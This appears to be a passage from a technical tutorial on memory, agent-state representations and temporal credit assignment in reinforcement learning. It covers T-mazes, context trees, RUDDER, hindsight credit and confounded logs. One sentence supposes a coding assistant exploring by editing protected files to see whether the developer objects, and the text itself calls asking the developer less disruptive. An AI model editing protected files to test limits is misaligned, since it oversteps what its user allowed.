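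A different weakness is that the states themselves can be worth predicting for reasons unrelated to reward. Suppose the sign in each episode repeated the sign from two episodes earlier. A map that remembered the last two signs would save a bit per episode in the state code and would eventually have the lower cost. The agent would gain nothing from it, because it reads the new sign anyway. Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2014), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning: State of the Art*, warn that this can lead to maps much larger than necessary. They describe an alternative that scores a map by how well it supports estimates of value:

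$$\mathrm{Cost}_{QL}(\Phi) = \min_{Q} \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t}\Big(r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a} Q(\Phi(h_{t+1}),a) - Q(\Phi(h_t),a_t)\Big)^2 + \mathrm{Reg}(\Phi)$$

The bracket is the difference between an action's estimated value and the value computed from the next step, and $\mathrm{Reg}$ is a penalty for complicated maps. In the example, the best estimate for each turn using a map without the sign is 1.95, which adds about 2.1 to the cost per episode. A map with the sign adds nothing to the cost, and remembering one more sign doesn't improve on this.

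### Four small tasks

A score is useful only if the agent can find a map that does well on it. Nguyen and colleagues searched among context trees, which define the state by a variable number of recent observations and actions. By their formula, the number of trees grows rapidly with the number of steps they can look back. With two possible observations and four possible actions, there are 5 trees that look back at most one step, 391,877 for two steps, and about $5.6 \times 10^{44}$ for three.

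They therefore used a random search that repeatedly split or merged part of a tree, kept changes that lowered the cost, and sometimes kept a worse tree to avoid getting stuck. Ten searches ran in parallel with different tolerances for worse trees and could exchange results. The agent took 5,000 random actions to produce a record, searched for a tree, and then used Q-learning on the resulting states.

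Nguyen and colleagues used the same settings for all four tasks. They measured each policy by its average reward over 5,000 actions and averaged the results of ten runs.

| Task | What the agent has to remember | States found | Comparison with U-Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid with uninformative observations | its own moves | 34 | both found the optimal policy |
| Tiger behind one of two doors | what it has heard | 39 | learned faster |
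| Cheese maze | how it reached its current cell | 43 | earned more |
| Kuhn poker, with three cards | the current hand | 89 | earned more, while U-Tree lost money |

The method also matched MC-AIXI-CTW, which averages over all context trees up to a chosen depth, and it took minutes while MC-AIXI-CTW took hours. Nguyen and colleagues attribute their method's advantage over U-Tree mainly to scoring whole trees instead of single splits.

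In the tiger task, the reward is 10 for opening the right door, −100 for opening the wrong one, and −1 for listening. Each time the agent listens, it gets a report that is correct 85% of the time. If it opens the door indicated by a single report, it loses 6.5 on average. After two reports that agree, it is about 97% sure, and opening the door gains 6.7 on average, so remembering the first report turns an expected loss into an expected gain. The learned policy was to listen twice, listen once more if the reports disagreed, and then follow the majority.

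This policy appears not to be optimal, although Nguyen and colleagues call it that. After a two-to-one split, the agent is again only 85% sure and should keep listening. Including the penalty for listening, their policy earns about 1.1 per episode, while listening until one door is two reports ahead earns about 4.0. To follow the better rule, the agent only has to track the current lead, a number from −2 to 2. A context tree is an awkward way to store this number because it has to list the sequences of reports that produce it.

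A short memory helps a lot in all four tasks. Daswani and colleagues report that the T-maze was not feasible for standard context trees but was solvable with looping suffix trees. In a looping suffix tree, a branch can return to an earlier point, so a long run of identical corridor cells does not require an equally long branch.

### When the agent's behaviour hides the feature

The 5,000 random actions address a second objection, that an agent's record depends on its policy. If the policy ignores a feature, the record may contain no evidence that the feature matters.

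Not every bad policy has this effect. An agent that always turns north at the junction still gets 4 after one sign and −0.1 after the other, and a test would find the difference. But suppose the agent can leave the maze at the start for a guaranteed reward of 3. An agent that does not remember the sign expects only 1.95 from staying, so it always leaves and gets 3, although it could earn 4 by staying and using the sign. Its returns are the same after both signs, so U-Tree has no basis for a split. Remembering the sign would not shorten Hutter's reward code either.

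The agent can escape this situation only by sometimes choosing the action that looks worse. If it stays in the maze in 5% of episodes and turns at random, each combination of sign and turn occurs in 1.25% of episodes. Averaging four results per combination, the number the U-Tree example needed, would take about 320 episodes. Those trials would reduce the agent's average reward by about 0.05 per episode.

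In a long corridor, random actions mostly delay the agent's arrival. Bakker trained a second network to predict where the value estimates would be wrong and made the agent explore more in those places. The agent learned to explore little in the corridor and a lot at the junction. Daswani and colleagues faced the same problem when they trained an agent on games played by a strong search program. Perfect play does not show the consequences of mistakes, so they forced the program to make some poor moves.

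For the coding assistant, this kind of exploration would mean editing protected files now and then to see whether the developer objects. Getting evidence from an outside source, such as by asking the developer, would be much less disruptive.

### Networks trained on reward

A neural network can learn the summary and the policy together, without choosing from a list of features or maps. At each step, a recurrent network updates its internal state and produces a score for every action. If the scores are wrong, training adjusts the weights that produced them, including those that determined what the network kept in its state.

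Training is difficult because an error at the junction has to change how the network processes a sign it saw many steps earlier. In an ordinary recurrent network, the training signal tends to shrink or explode as it passes back through each step. If it lost 10% per step, about 0.5% would be left after fifty steps. Long short-term memory (LSTM), the design Bakker used, has memory cells that preserve both the stored value and the training signal. Gates control when information enters a cell, when it affects the output and when the cell resets.

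Bakker's LSTM network had only three memory cells. He trained it ten times for each corridor length and counted a run as successful if the agent turned correctly in more than 80% of cases while still exploring. All ten runs succeeded for every length he tried up to 50, and the success rate fell gradually for longer corridors. An older kind of recurrent network and a lookup table with one switchable memory bit handled only much shorter corridors. Random corridor readings hardly affected the LSTM.

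He also gave it a harder problem, balancing a pole on a cart when the left and right controls were sometimes reversed. The agent saw which way the controls worked only during the first second. In two of ten runs it learned to balance the pole indefinitely, after an average of 6.25 million steps. In the other eight it kept the pole balanced for hundreds or thousands of steps. A network can learn to remember a single fact for a very long time, but this may take millions of training steps.

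A transformer instead processes all the observations in its window at once and learns how much weight to give each of them, so the sign does not have to be preserved through fifty updates. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bridging State and History Representations* that a recurrent network can compute its next state from the current state, the action and the new observation, while a transformer in general cannot. The transformer's internal summary may be small, but the agent still has to store the history in its window to compute the next one.

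A network trained on reward alone can ignore details that don't affect reward, such as a flickering lamp. Ni and colleagues classify the summary of the history that this training aims for as one that preserves the best achievable value of each action. If rewards are rare, though, the network gets very little feedback about what to remember.

### Predicting the next agent state

One way to get more feedback is self-predictive learning, which also trains the network to predict its own next state. Every step then provides an example, whether or not it brings a reward. This training aims at the second condition for an information state, the one about predicting the next state.

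The condition is not enough alone. A network that gave every history the same state could predict its next state perfectly and would be useless. The states therefore have to meet some other requirement, and Subramanian and colleagues used reward prediction. Ni and colleagues prove that an agent which already learns values does not need a separate reward model. If the values are correct and the state predicts its successor, the expected reward follows:

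$$R(z,a) = Q(z,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(z',a') \,\Big|\, z,a\Big]$$

Here $z'$ is the next state. The proof rearranges the usual definition of value, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. In the last corridor cell of Bakker's maze, for example, walking on has a value of 3.92 for an agent that knows the sign, and the junction has a value of 4. With a discount factor of 0.98, the formula gives 3.92 − 0.98 × 4 = 0, the correct reward for that step.

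This result allows a simple training method with a single added loss. In its simplest form, the loss is

$$\big\lVert g(f(h),a) - \bar{f}(h') \big\rVert^2$$

where $f$ turns the history into a state, $g$ predicts the next state, and $h'$ is the history one step later. The bar means that training treats the target as fixed, either as it stands or as a slowly updated copy. Otherwise the network could reduce the loss by moving the target towards the prediction, and all its states might become the same. Ni and colleagues argue that fixing the target can prevent this collapse.

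When the next state is uncertain, a model trained with squared error learns to predict only the average next state. If the agent is about to read a sign that is equally likely to point north or south, the prediction that minimizes squared error is halfway between the two resulting states. Ni and colleagues distinguish predicting this average from the stronger condition of predicting the whole distribution. Their method can also use losses that compare distributions.

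In the T-maze, self-prediction could help a transformer that has learned to look up the sign when it reaches the junction but leaves it out of its states in the corridor. The corridor states would fail to predict the state at the junction, and the added loss would train them to include the sign. But if no state contains the sign, the states can predict each other without it, so the agent still has to learn from reward that the sign matters.

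Predicting observations would not solve this either, because nothing the agent sees later depends on the sign. Ni and colleagues tested their method on fully observable tasks, tasks with distractions, and partially observable tasks with sparse rewards. They report that the experiments support the theory and call their advice to practitioners preliminary.

### Judging a summary by the questions it can answer

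In *Descriptive History Representations*, Tennenholtz, Jeong and colleagues (2025) train a summary so that it can be used to answer questions about the history and about what will happen next. For a film recommender, the questions might include which of two films a user would prefer and how likely the user is to leave. The summary can be ordinary text, somewhat like the notes a language-model agent writes for itself.

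The formal definition starts with a set of questions whose answers are sufficient for some purpose, such as predicting the value of any policy. A summary is a descriptive history representation if someone who sees only the summary can give the same answers, with the same probabilities, as someone who sees the whole history. The summary is then sufficient for that purpose, because the answers contain all the necessary information. In the T-maze, the answer to "Which way did the sign point?" would be enough at the junction. Older ideas fit the same definition. For instance, an agent that keeps the probability of each hidden state can answer one question about each state.

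Tennenholtz and colleagues train three components together. An encoder writes the summary, an answer agent answers questions from the summary alone, and a decision agent uses it to choose actions. The joint objective is

$$\max \;\; (1-\lambda)\,V(\pi) \;-\; \lambda\, D_f\big(d^{*} \,\Vert\, d\big)$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the expected return, $D_f$ measures the distance between the distributions of correct answers $d^{*}$ and given answers $d$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. At $\lambda = 0$ only reward counts, and at $\lambda = 1$ only the answers do.

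During training, the program splits each recorded interaction into a history and its future. A question generator receives both parts and writes questions with known answers, for example about an item that the user later rated. The encoder receives only the history. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the answer agent's replies from the correct ones, and its output becomes part of the reward for the encoder and the answer agent. The agent does not need the question generator after training.

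The experiments used two public datasets, MovieLens 25M film ratings and Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. The encoder read a user's past items and ratings and produced a written profile. For Amazon, it also read descriptions, prices and reviews. A language model helped generate the questions. Tennenholtz and colleagues report that the profiles predicted users' preferences and behaviour and improved recommendations. A person can also read a profile to see what the agent has kept and notice errors, which is hardly possible with a vector of numbers.

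Questions can make up for sparse reward. A T-maze agent could practise answering the question about the sign at every step, long before it reached the junction. But someone has to know to ask this question, and Tennenholtz and colleagues acknowledge that designing a generator of sufficient questions can be difficult. The guarantee does not cover facts that the generated questions leave out.

Knowing what happened later helps a generator choose questions about earlier history. Given the coding assistant's record for the whole week, it could take Monday's history and ask whether the developer would undo an edit to the configuration file. A summary of Monday would have to include her instruction to support the correct answer. The generator could find this question in the record only because the assistant later made such an edit and the developer undid it.

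## Crediting past actions for later reward

If the coding assistant had kept Monday's instruction, it would have known on Friday to leave the configuration file alone. Memory supplies past observations, such as this instruction, when the agent needs them. To learn that such instructions are worth keeping, the assistant also has to connect Friday's undo with its failure to write a note four days earlier. This is credit assignment, which means working out how much each past action contributed to a later reward.

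### Memory and credit in the two mazes

An agent can need one of these without the other. Someone who sees the whole board of a game but learns the total score only at the end can play perfectly without remembering anything, yet still has to work out which of many moves raised the score. Ni and colleagues, who built the passive and active T-mazes in 2023, measure the two requirements separately. The memory length of a policy is the number of recent observations on which its actions depend. The credit assignment length of a history $h$ is

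$$c(h) = \min\{\, n : G_n(h,a^*) > G_n(h,a) \ \text{for every worse action } a \,\}$$

where $a^*$ is the best action and $G_n$ the expected sum of the next $n$ rewards. It counts how many rewards the agent has to wait for before the best action starts to look better than the others. A task's credit assignment length is the longest such wait under an optimal policy.

In the passive maze, the agent loses reward as soon as it falls behind, so the credit assignment length is 1, while the memory length is the whole episode. In the active maze, the agent is rewarded for stepping back to read the sign only when it reaches the junction, so both lengths equal the length of the episode. By the same measure, Bakker's original maze also requires both memory and credit assignment over the whole episode, so a failure there does not show which ability the agent lacked.

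Ni and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, one with an LSTM and one with a small GPT-2-style transformer. In the T-mazes, both learned by the same variant of Q-learning. In the image-based tasks, both used an actor-critic method, which trains a policy alongside estimates of how good its actions are. Training lasted up to 10 million steps, and each result is an average of ten runs.

| Task | Length in steps | Transformer | LSTM |
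|---|---|---|---|
| Passive maze | 50 to 1,500 | solves it at every length | falls below 0.5, the best score without memory, at 250 |
| Active maze | about 100 | does better than the LSTM | does worse than the transformer |
| Active maze | 250 | fails | fails |
| Key-to-Door, a maze seen as images | 250 | low success rate | low success rate |

In Key-to-Door, the agent must pick up a key, spend a long time collecting apples, and then open a door. Larger transformers, with two or four layers, did much better at lengths up to about 100 steps in the active maze and 120 in Key-to-Door, but not at longer ones. Four layers were no better than two.

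Ni and colleagues conclude that credit assignment was the obstacle in the active maze, because their transformers could remember a sign for 1,500 steps and, judging by their returns, reached the junction. This is reasonable, but the agent also gets far fewer chances to learn what the sign is for in the active maze, where it sees the sign only when it happens to step back, than in the passive maze, where every episode begins with the sign. The transformers' success with memory also didn't fully carry over to an image-based task where the agent had to remember a colour. At long delays they did only slightly better than LSTMs, and their success rate stayed near one third, about what an agent without memory achieves.

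Later experiments have revised the findings on memory more than those on credit. In *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025), Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues let the agent choose which observation to discard whenever its memory is full. With room for only two observations, agents trained in a passive maze of length 16 solved one of length 1,000,000 every time, whether they used a transformer, an LSTM or a simpler network. In the active maze, a Q-learning agent with this memory earned as much reward as one whose window covered the whole maze. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reverses the earlier ranking of transformers and LSTMs. In an endless T-maze, where each new sign replaces the last, an LSTM agent succeeded in most tasks, while a transformer agent achieved nothing useful on those that clearly required rewriting its memory.

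*Memo* (2025) argues that transformers help with credit assignment because attention can carry a later error directly back to an early observation. In its T-maze test, a purely recurrent version never held a perfect score for three checkpoints in a row. But the agent in that test receives the clue at the start and can only walk forward, so the test shows how well a network learns to retain a clue, not whether the agent would learn to go and find one. To learn that, the agent has to credit an early action for a later reward, and how it does so depends mainly on the learning rule.

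### What credit measures

Definitions of credit vary in their mathematics but share an idea that goes back to Marvin Minsky in 1961. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe credit as the influence of an action on an outcome and write it as a function

$$K(c, a, g)$$

of a context $c$, an action $a$ and a goal $g$. The context must include the present situation, such as the agent state, and may include what happened afterwards. The credit assignment problem is to estimate $K$ from experience. Researchers choose different functions for $K$, and the survey describes a trade-off between how informative a function is and how easily an agent can learn it. Expected return, for instance, is fairly easy to learn, but it measures correlation, which may differ from what an action caused.

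One common choice is the advantage,

$$A(z,a) = Q(z,a) - V(z)$$

where $Q(z,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $z$ and then follows its current policy, and $V(z)$ is the value of the state under that policy.

A four-step version of the active maze illustrates this. The agent first reads the sign or skips it. It then takes two steps down the corridor, each on the left or the right, and its choice of side has no effect. Finally, it turns at the junction. A correct turn earns a reward of 1, which is the only reward, and there is no discounting. The agent currently reads the sign in half of its episodes. It turns correctly 90% of the time if it has read the sign, since it still makes some random moves, and 50% if it hasn't.

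The expected return is then 0.9 after reading, 0.5 after skipping and 0.7 at the start. Reading has an advantage of 0.2 and skipping has an advantage of −0.2. Walking on the left has an advantage of 0, and a correct turn after reading has an advantage of 0.1. If the agent reads the sign, walks on the left twice, turns correctly and receives 1, all its actions belong to an optimal policy, but a good method should give the walking no credit. An agent can know an optimal policy without knowing which of its actions were necessary. Pignatelli and colleagues make the same point with a task in which only the first action affects the outcome.

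### Whole-episode returns

The simplest method, often called Monte Carlo estimation, credits every action with the return that followed it. In the example, all four actions get 1, including the two meaningless steps down the corridor. Averaging over many episodes corrects this, because episodes that begin with reading average 0.9 and those that begin with skipping average 0.5, while the two sides of the corridor average the same. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the parameters $\theta$ of the policy directly, can use the same returns:

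$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid z_t)$$

Each term makes an action more likely in proportion to the return $G_t$ that came after it. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay on LessWrong, explains why this works even though it rewards useless actions. Good actions are still reinforced more on average, and the mistaken adjustments tend to cancel out, though they make the estimate much noisier.

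The example shows how high that price can be. The variance of the return is 0.09 after reading and 0.25 after skipping. For the difference of 0.4 between the two averages to be twice its standard error, the agent needs

$$n = \frac{4\,(0.09 + 0.25)}{0.4^2} \approx 9$$

episodes of each kind. Now let the corridor have 100 steps, each with a random reward of +1 or −1 that the agent cannot influence. This adds 100 to both variances, and $n$ rises to about 5,000. Subtracting the expected return from $G_t$, as many methods do, doesn't help with this noise because its average is already zero.

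Learning from whole-episode returns works even if the agent state lacks the Markov property, but it requires dividing experience into episodes. The LessWrong essay calls this division a strong assumption about which rewards could belong to which actions, since it implies that an action and a reward may be connected only if they fall in the same episode. The coding assistant's week has no episode boundaries. If each session counted as an episode, Friday's undo could not affect what the assistant learned about Monday.

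### Temporal-difference learning and eligibility traces

Temporal-difference learning updates its estimates after every step without waiting for the end. It compares the value of the current state with the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(z_{t+1}) - V(z_t), \qquad V(z_t) \leftarrow V(z_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of each adjustment. If the values are already correct, $\delta_t$ is a good measure of credit. In the example, the value rises from 0.7 to 0.9 when the agent reads the sign and stays there through the corridor. A correct turn then earns 1. The differences of 0.2, 0, 0 and 0.1 match the advantages. Random rewards in the corridor would affect only the steps where they occurred.

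Learning the correct values takes much longer. Suppose they all start at 0, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and every episode follows the same successful path. The first success raises only the value of the junction, to 0.1. The second raises the value of the corridor state just before the junction to 0.01. The starting state's value doesn't change until the fourth success, which raises it to 0.0001. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates needed to correct such errors grows exponentially with the delay. The Q-learning in the active maze also passes reward back one step at a time, which helps explain why changing the network made so little difference at 250 steps.

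Eligibility traces speed this up by letting one reward update many earlier states at once. Each state has a trace $e$ that rises by 1 when the agent visits the state and then fades:

$$e_t(z) = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1}(z) + \mathbf{1}[z_t = z], \qquad V(z) \leftarrow V(z) + \alpha\,\delta_t\, e_t(z)$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the trace fades. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the traces in the example when the reward arrives are 1 at the junction, 0.9 and 0.81 in the corridor, and 0.729 at the start. A single success therefore raises the value of the starting state by 0.0729. This method, TD(λ), still gives the corridor more credit than reading the sign, because it treats recent steps as more relevant. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) accept that time is a reasonable substitute for relevance in many tasks but argue that an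 agent can learn a better one.

Over long delays, the fading leaves almost no credit for early actions. If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.99, an action 500 steps before the reward gets

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$$

of the credit that the last action gets. If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.9, the share falls below that after only 50 steps. Setting both numbers to 1 stops the fading, but the method then amounts to using whole-episode returns, with all their noise.

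Temporal-difference learning also assumes that the agent state contains what it needs to predict the return. If the agent in the example forgets in the corridor whether it has read the sign, the corridor has a value of 0.7 in either case. The estimate is then 0.7 both before and after reading, so without traces, reading gets no credit however much the agent practices. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested a similar case, in which the first of several actions decides the outcome but the states in between look identical. An agent that relied on value estimates in those states could not learn which action was better. An agent that used whole-episode returns could learn this, but did worse once the rewards along the way became noisy.

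### Paying each step the change in predicted return

RUDDER moves the reward to the steps that made it likely. Arjona-Medina and colleagues train an LSTM on completed episodes to predict the final return at every step, and then pay the agent the change in that prediction:

$$r'_{t+1} = g_t - g_{t-1}$$

Here $g_t$ is the prediction after the agent's action at step $t$, and $r'$ replaces the original reward. Ideally, the prediction equals the expected return of that action.

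If the LSTM predicts accurately, its prediction $g$ rises from 0.7 to 0.9 when the agent in the example reads the sign, stays at 0.9 in the corridor and reaches 1 with the correct turn. The agent gets 0.2 for reading, nothing for walking and 0.1 for the turn. The first step also gets the starting prediction of 0.7, but this is the same whether the agent reads the sign or skips it, so it doesn't affect the comparison. These rewards add up to the original reward of 1. If the last prediction is wrong, a final correction makes up the difference. Since every episode keeps its total reward, the best policy stays the same even when the LSTM predicts badly.

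Temporal-difference learning would produce these same numbers if its values were correct. RUDDER instead trains the LSTM on whole episodes, so the LSTM can link the first action to the return without updating every state in between. This turns credit assignment into a prediction problem, but the LSTM has to keep information about the first action in its memory until the end of the episode.

The LSTM can predict the return accurately and still credit the wrong step. If the state at the junction shows that the agent knows the sign, the LSTM can ignore everything before the junction and predict a high return only once the agent gets there. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this explaining away. They reduce it by giving the LSTM differences between consecutive steps instead of full states, so the change from not knowing the sign to knowing it appears only at the step where it happened.

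The RUDDER paper tests its method on several small tasks with delayed rewards. In one, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid, and only the first two matter. Going up and then right gives a reward of $-50$ at the second move and $150$ at the end, for a total of $100$, while any other start gives $50$ at the second move and nothing later. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and no discounting, an eligibility trace carries only about $22.5$ of the $150$ back to the second move on the first success, so the best move appears to be worth about $-27.5$. RUDDER learned this task faster than every method it was compared with, and its lead grew exponentially as the delay increased.

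The improvement was smaller on 52 Atari games, where Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, with and without RUDDER. PPO with RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and had higher final scores on 29, while PPO alone scored higher on the other 23. The gains were clearest on four games the researchers had selected for their delayed rewards, including Bowling. They trained the LSTM on chunks of 500 frames, which limited how far back it could assign credit.

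The method assumes episodes that end, no discounting, and a reward that arrives at the end. According to Arjona-Medina and colleagues, it may not help when rewards are prompt, because training the LSTM takes extra time. The LSTM also has trouble with very long sequences, and its errors can create misleading intermediate rewards. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several later alternatives. One trains a model to assign a reward to every step so that their sum matches the return, and another does this with random subsets of the steps. The simplest spreads the return evenly, so each action in the example would get 0.25, and the one that mattered would stand out only after averaging over many episodes.

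### Comparing an action's probability before and after the outcome

In hindsight credit assignment, Harutyunyan and colleagues compare the probability that the policy would choose an action with the probability that it chose that action, given the later outcome. If the two probabilities are equal, the action was irrelevant to the outcome.

In one version, the outcome is the return. Let $p(a \mid z, G)$ be the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $z$, given that the return was $G$. The credit for the action is then

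$$\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid z)}{p(a \mid z, G)}\right) G$$

The agent in the example reads the sign in 50% of all episodes. Among successful episodes, it reads the sign in 0.45/0.70, or about 64%. Reading therefore gets a credit of $1 - 0.5/0.643 \approx 0.22$. Walking on the left is as common in successful episodes as in all episodes, so it gets 0. The correct turn gets $1 - 0.9/1 = 0.1$. Averaged over all episodes that begin with reading, the credit for reading is 0.2, which is its advantage.

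The methods differ most when the agent skips the sign and wins by luck.

| Method | Credit for reading, after a win | Credit for skipping, after a win |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-episode return | 1 | 1 |
| Eligibility trace, λ = 0.9, on the first success | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| RUDDER with accurate predictions, without the starting 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Hindsight credit based on the return | 0.22 | −0.4 |

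RUDDER and hindsight credit both penalise skipping, even though the episode succeeded, and give the lucky turn a credit of 0.5. Each method needs an estimate learned from earlier episodes to do this.

The second version looks at which states the agent reached afterwards:

$$Q(z_t,a) = r(z_t,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge1} \gamma^k \, \frac{p(a \mid z_t, z_{t+k})}{\pi(a \mid z_t)} \, r_{t+k+1}\right]$$

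The agent estimates the expected immediate reward $r(z_t,a)$ separately, without a ratio. It weights each later reward by how much more likely the action becomes once the agent knows it reached the state where that reward came. Because the expectation covers episodes that began with any action, one episode can update the estimates for every action available at the start, including those the agent didn't take.

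Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this on a chain of states where the agent could take a shortcut to the goal or continue along a slow path. When the policy rarely chose the shortcut, ordinary estimates of its advantage became unreliable, while the hindsight estimates remained accurate. In the task with identical-looking states, the state-based version was the least affected by noise. The intermediate states carried no information about the first action, so their ratios were 1 and their random rewards dropped out of the advantage. The return-based version did no better than the standard method because it had to learn how noise affected the return. In a task that hid the resulting state from the agent, the return-based version still helped and outperformed the state-based version, which had nothing useful to condition on.

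A state can also contain too much information about past actions. If the agent state in the maze records whether the agent read the sign, the probability of having read it is either 1 or 0 at every later step. The ratio is then 2 or 0 when the agent reads half the time, and 100 or 0 when it reads 1% of the time. The method would then only reweight whole-episode returns, and all the noise would come back. A state that keeps a full record of past actions always has this problem.

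In practice the agent doesn't know $p$ and has to estimate it, as *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) notes. It can use ordinary supervised learning to predict, from the earlier state and the outcome, which action it took. But *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning these probabilities from limited data as an open question, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) describes practical difficulties in estimating the ratio. Harutyunyan and colleagues ran small tests and left using the method with large neural networks to future work. For the coding assistant, the ratio would compare how often it fails to write a note in general with how often it had failed to write one before an undo, and a week with one developer provides only one example to estimate this from.

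## Telling causes from correlations in the agent's own record

The credit methods described so far work from the agent's record of what it did and what return followed. An action that often precedes a high return may have caused it, but something else may have caused both. Suppose the coding assistant asks the developer for permission before some edits but not others, and every session ends well. The agent can't tell from this record whether asking made any difference.

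The argument that a record may be insufficient has five steps:

1. A log contains histories, actions and rewards, and nothing else.
2. An action's effect is the difference between the reward that followed it and the reward that would have followed another action in the same situation.
3. The agent takes only one action on each occasion, so the log contains only one of these two rewards.
4. Other occasions can supply the missing reward only if they were alike in everything that influenced both the action and the reward.
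5. The log may omit something that influenced both.

If all five steps hold, different effects can fit the same log. Someone who uses "credit" to mean only that an action predicts reward can reject step 2. Step 5 depends on how the log was produced. If the agent chose its actions using only the recorded history and its own random numbers, nothing outside the log could have influenced its choices. But a compaction may have removed text the agent relied on, or the log may come from a person or another model that had information missing from it. Statisticians call such an omitted influence a confounder.

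### One log, two worlds

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, proves that it may be impossible to tell from a log even whether an action helps or harms. The proof uses a fair coin that the log omits. The recorded history is the same every time. The agent takes action 1 when the coin lands heads and action 0 when it lands tails, and the reward is always 1. Half of the log's entries therefore show action 0 and half show action 1, all with reward 1.

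Let $R^0$ be the reward if the agent takes action 0 and $R^1$ the reward if it takes action 1. The log shows $R^0$ for tails and $R^1$ for heads. It never shows $R^1$ for tails or $R^0$ for heads, so it doesn't restrict those values.

| World | Coin | Action taken | $R^0$ | $R^1$ | $R^1 - R^0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 helps | tails | 0 | 1 | 1 (unseen) | 0 |
| Action 1 helps | heads | 1 | 0 (unseen) | 1 | 1 |
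| Action 1 harms | tails | 0 | 1 | 0 (unseen) | −1 |
| Action 1 harms | heads | 1 | 1 (unseen) | 1 | 0 |

Averaged over the coin, action 1 raises the reward by 1/2 in one world and lowers it by 1/2 in the other. If the two unseen rewards were equal, action 1 would have no effect on average, and the log would still be the same.

For the coding assistant, heads could mean that a file belongs to another team, and action 1 could mean asking before editing it. In the world where asking helps, editing the other team's file without asking would have ruined the session. In the world where asking harms, nobody would have minded that edit, but asking needlessly about the developer's own file would have made her give up. The assistant never did either, so every session ended well in both worlds.

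A longer log would only repeat the same two entries. Both actions have an average return of 1, so comparing averages and hindsight credit assignment both give a difference of zero, which is wrong in both worlds.

Zhang gives two conditions under which an agent can learn an action's effect from logged data. Among entries with the same recorded state, the choice of action must be unrelated to the rewards that either action would have brought (conditional exchangeability). Both actions must also have some chance of being taken in that state (positivity). Adding the coin to the log would satisfy the first condition but not the second, because the agent never takes action 1 on tails. If the agent also did the opposite of what the coin dictated on a random 10% of occasions, each missing combination of coin and action would appear in 5% of the entries, and the agent could tell from the log which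 world it was in.

### Trying both actions from the same state

An agent that can return to an earlier state can observe both rewards. Let $x$ be the full state just before the action, including anything hidden that could affect what follows. Zhang defines the effect of action $a$ as

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a) - R(a') \,\big|\, x, \; a' \sim q, \; \rho\big]$$

where $q$ is a stated rule for choosing the alternative action $a'$, and $\rho$ specifies everything after the action: the continuation policy, how long it runs, how the result is scored and where the randomness comes from.

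If both branches start from the same $x$, both actions are possible there, and both branches follow $\rho$, then the average difference between their returns is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$, because the mean return in each branch is the expected return of its action. In the coin example, restoring the state also restores the coin, so in the world where action 1 helps, the difference is 0 after tails and 1 after heads, and averages 1/2.

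The estimate always depends on which alternative the action is compared with. In the four-step maze from the previous section, reading the sign is worth 0.4 compared with skipping it, but only 0.2 compared with the agent's usual behaviour, which is to read it half the time.

Whether an action helps or hurts can depend on how the agent chooses its later actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, while starting with a diamond wins only if the next two picks are also diamonds. A diamond is therefore the worse opening if the later picks are random, because it wins only a quarter of the time, but the better opening if the player will keep picking diamonds, because it then always wins. A model trained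 on random players and asked to imitate the winners would open with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would always win after opening with a diamond.

Using the same random numbers in both branches can greatly reduce the noise in the measured difference without changing its expected value. In the maze with random corridor rewards, replaying the same rewards in both branches makes them cancel, so about nine pairs of runs are enough instead of about 5,000.

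### What has to be restored

Restoring a language-model agent's state means restoring the environment, including files, databases, web pages and running programs, as well as the model's execution state and the source of randomness. The execution state includes the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results that the model stores as it processes text. The two branches must use either the same random numbers or independent draws from the same distribution.

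Giving the transcript back to the model restores the text but not the environment. A web page may have changed since, or a service may refuse requests it accepted before. The transcript contains the results of database queries but not the rest of the database. If the environment includes a person, such as the developer, no one can restore that person's earlier state.

Re-reading the text can distort the comparison even when there is no outside environment. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, tested this on solutions to school mathematics problems. The experiment stopped each solution at a token where the model's two most likely choices were close, let the model continue several times from each choice, and compared how often the answers were correct. It did this three times:

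- resuming from the stored execution state
- repeating that procedure exactly
- giving the model the text so far as a new prompt

In the main configuration, the exact repeat changed the sign of the credit estimate, or changed it to or from zero, in 15% of the cases that counted. Re-reading the text caused such changes in 34%. Across six configurations, the rate was 14 to 28 percentage points higher with re-reading than with an exact repeat.

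The cause was rounding. Computers round as they add, so a sum depends slightly on the order in which the numbers are added. That order depends on which other requests the hardware is processing and on whether the model reads the text in bulk or generates it token by token. A tiny difference can change the model's choice when two options are nearly tied. When Matteson used software that keeps the order fixed, all three procedures gave identical results.

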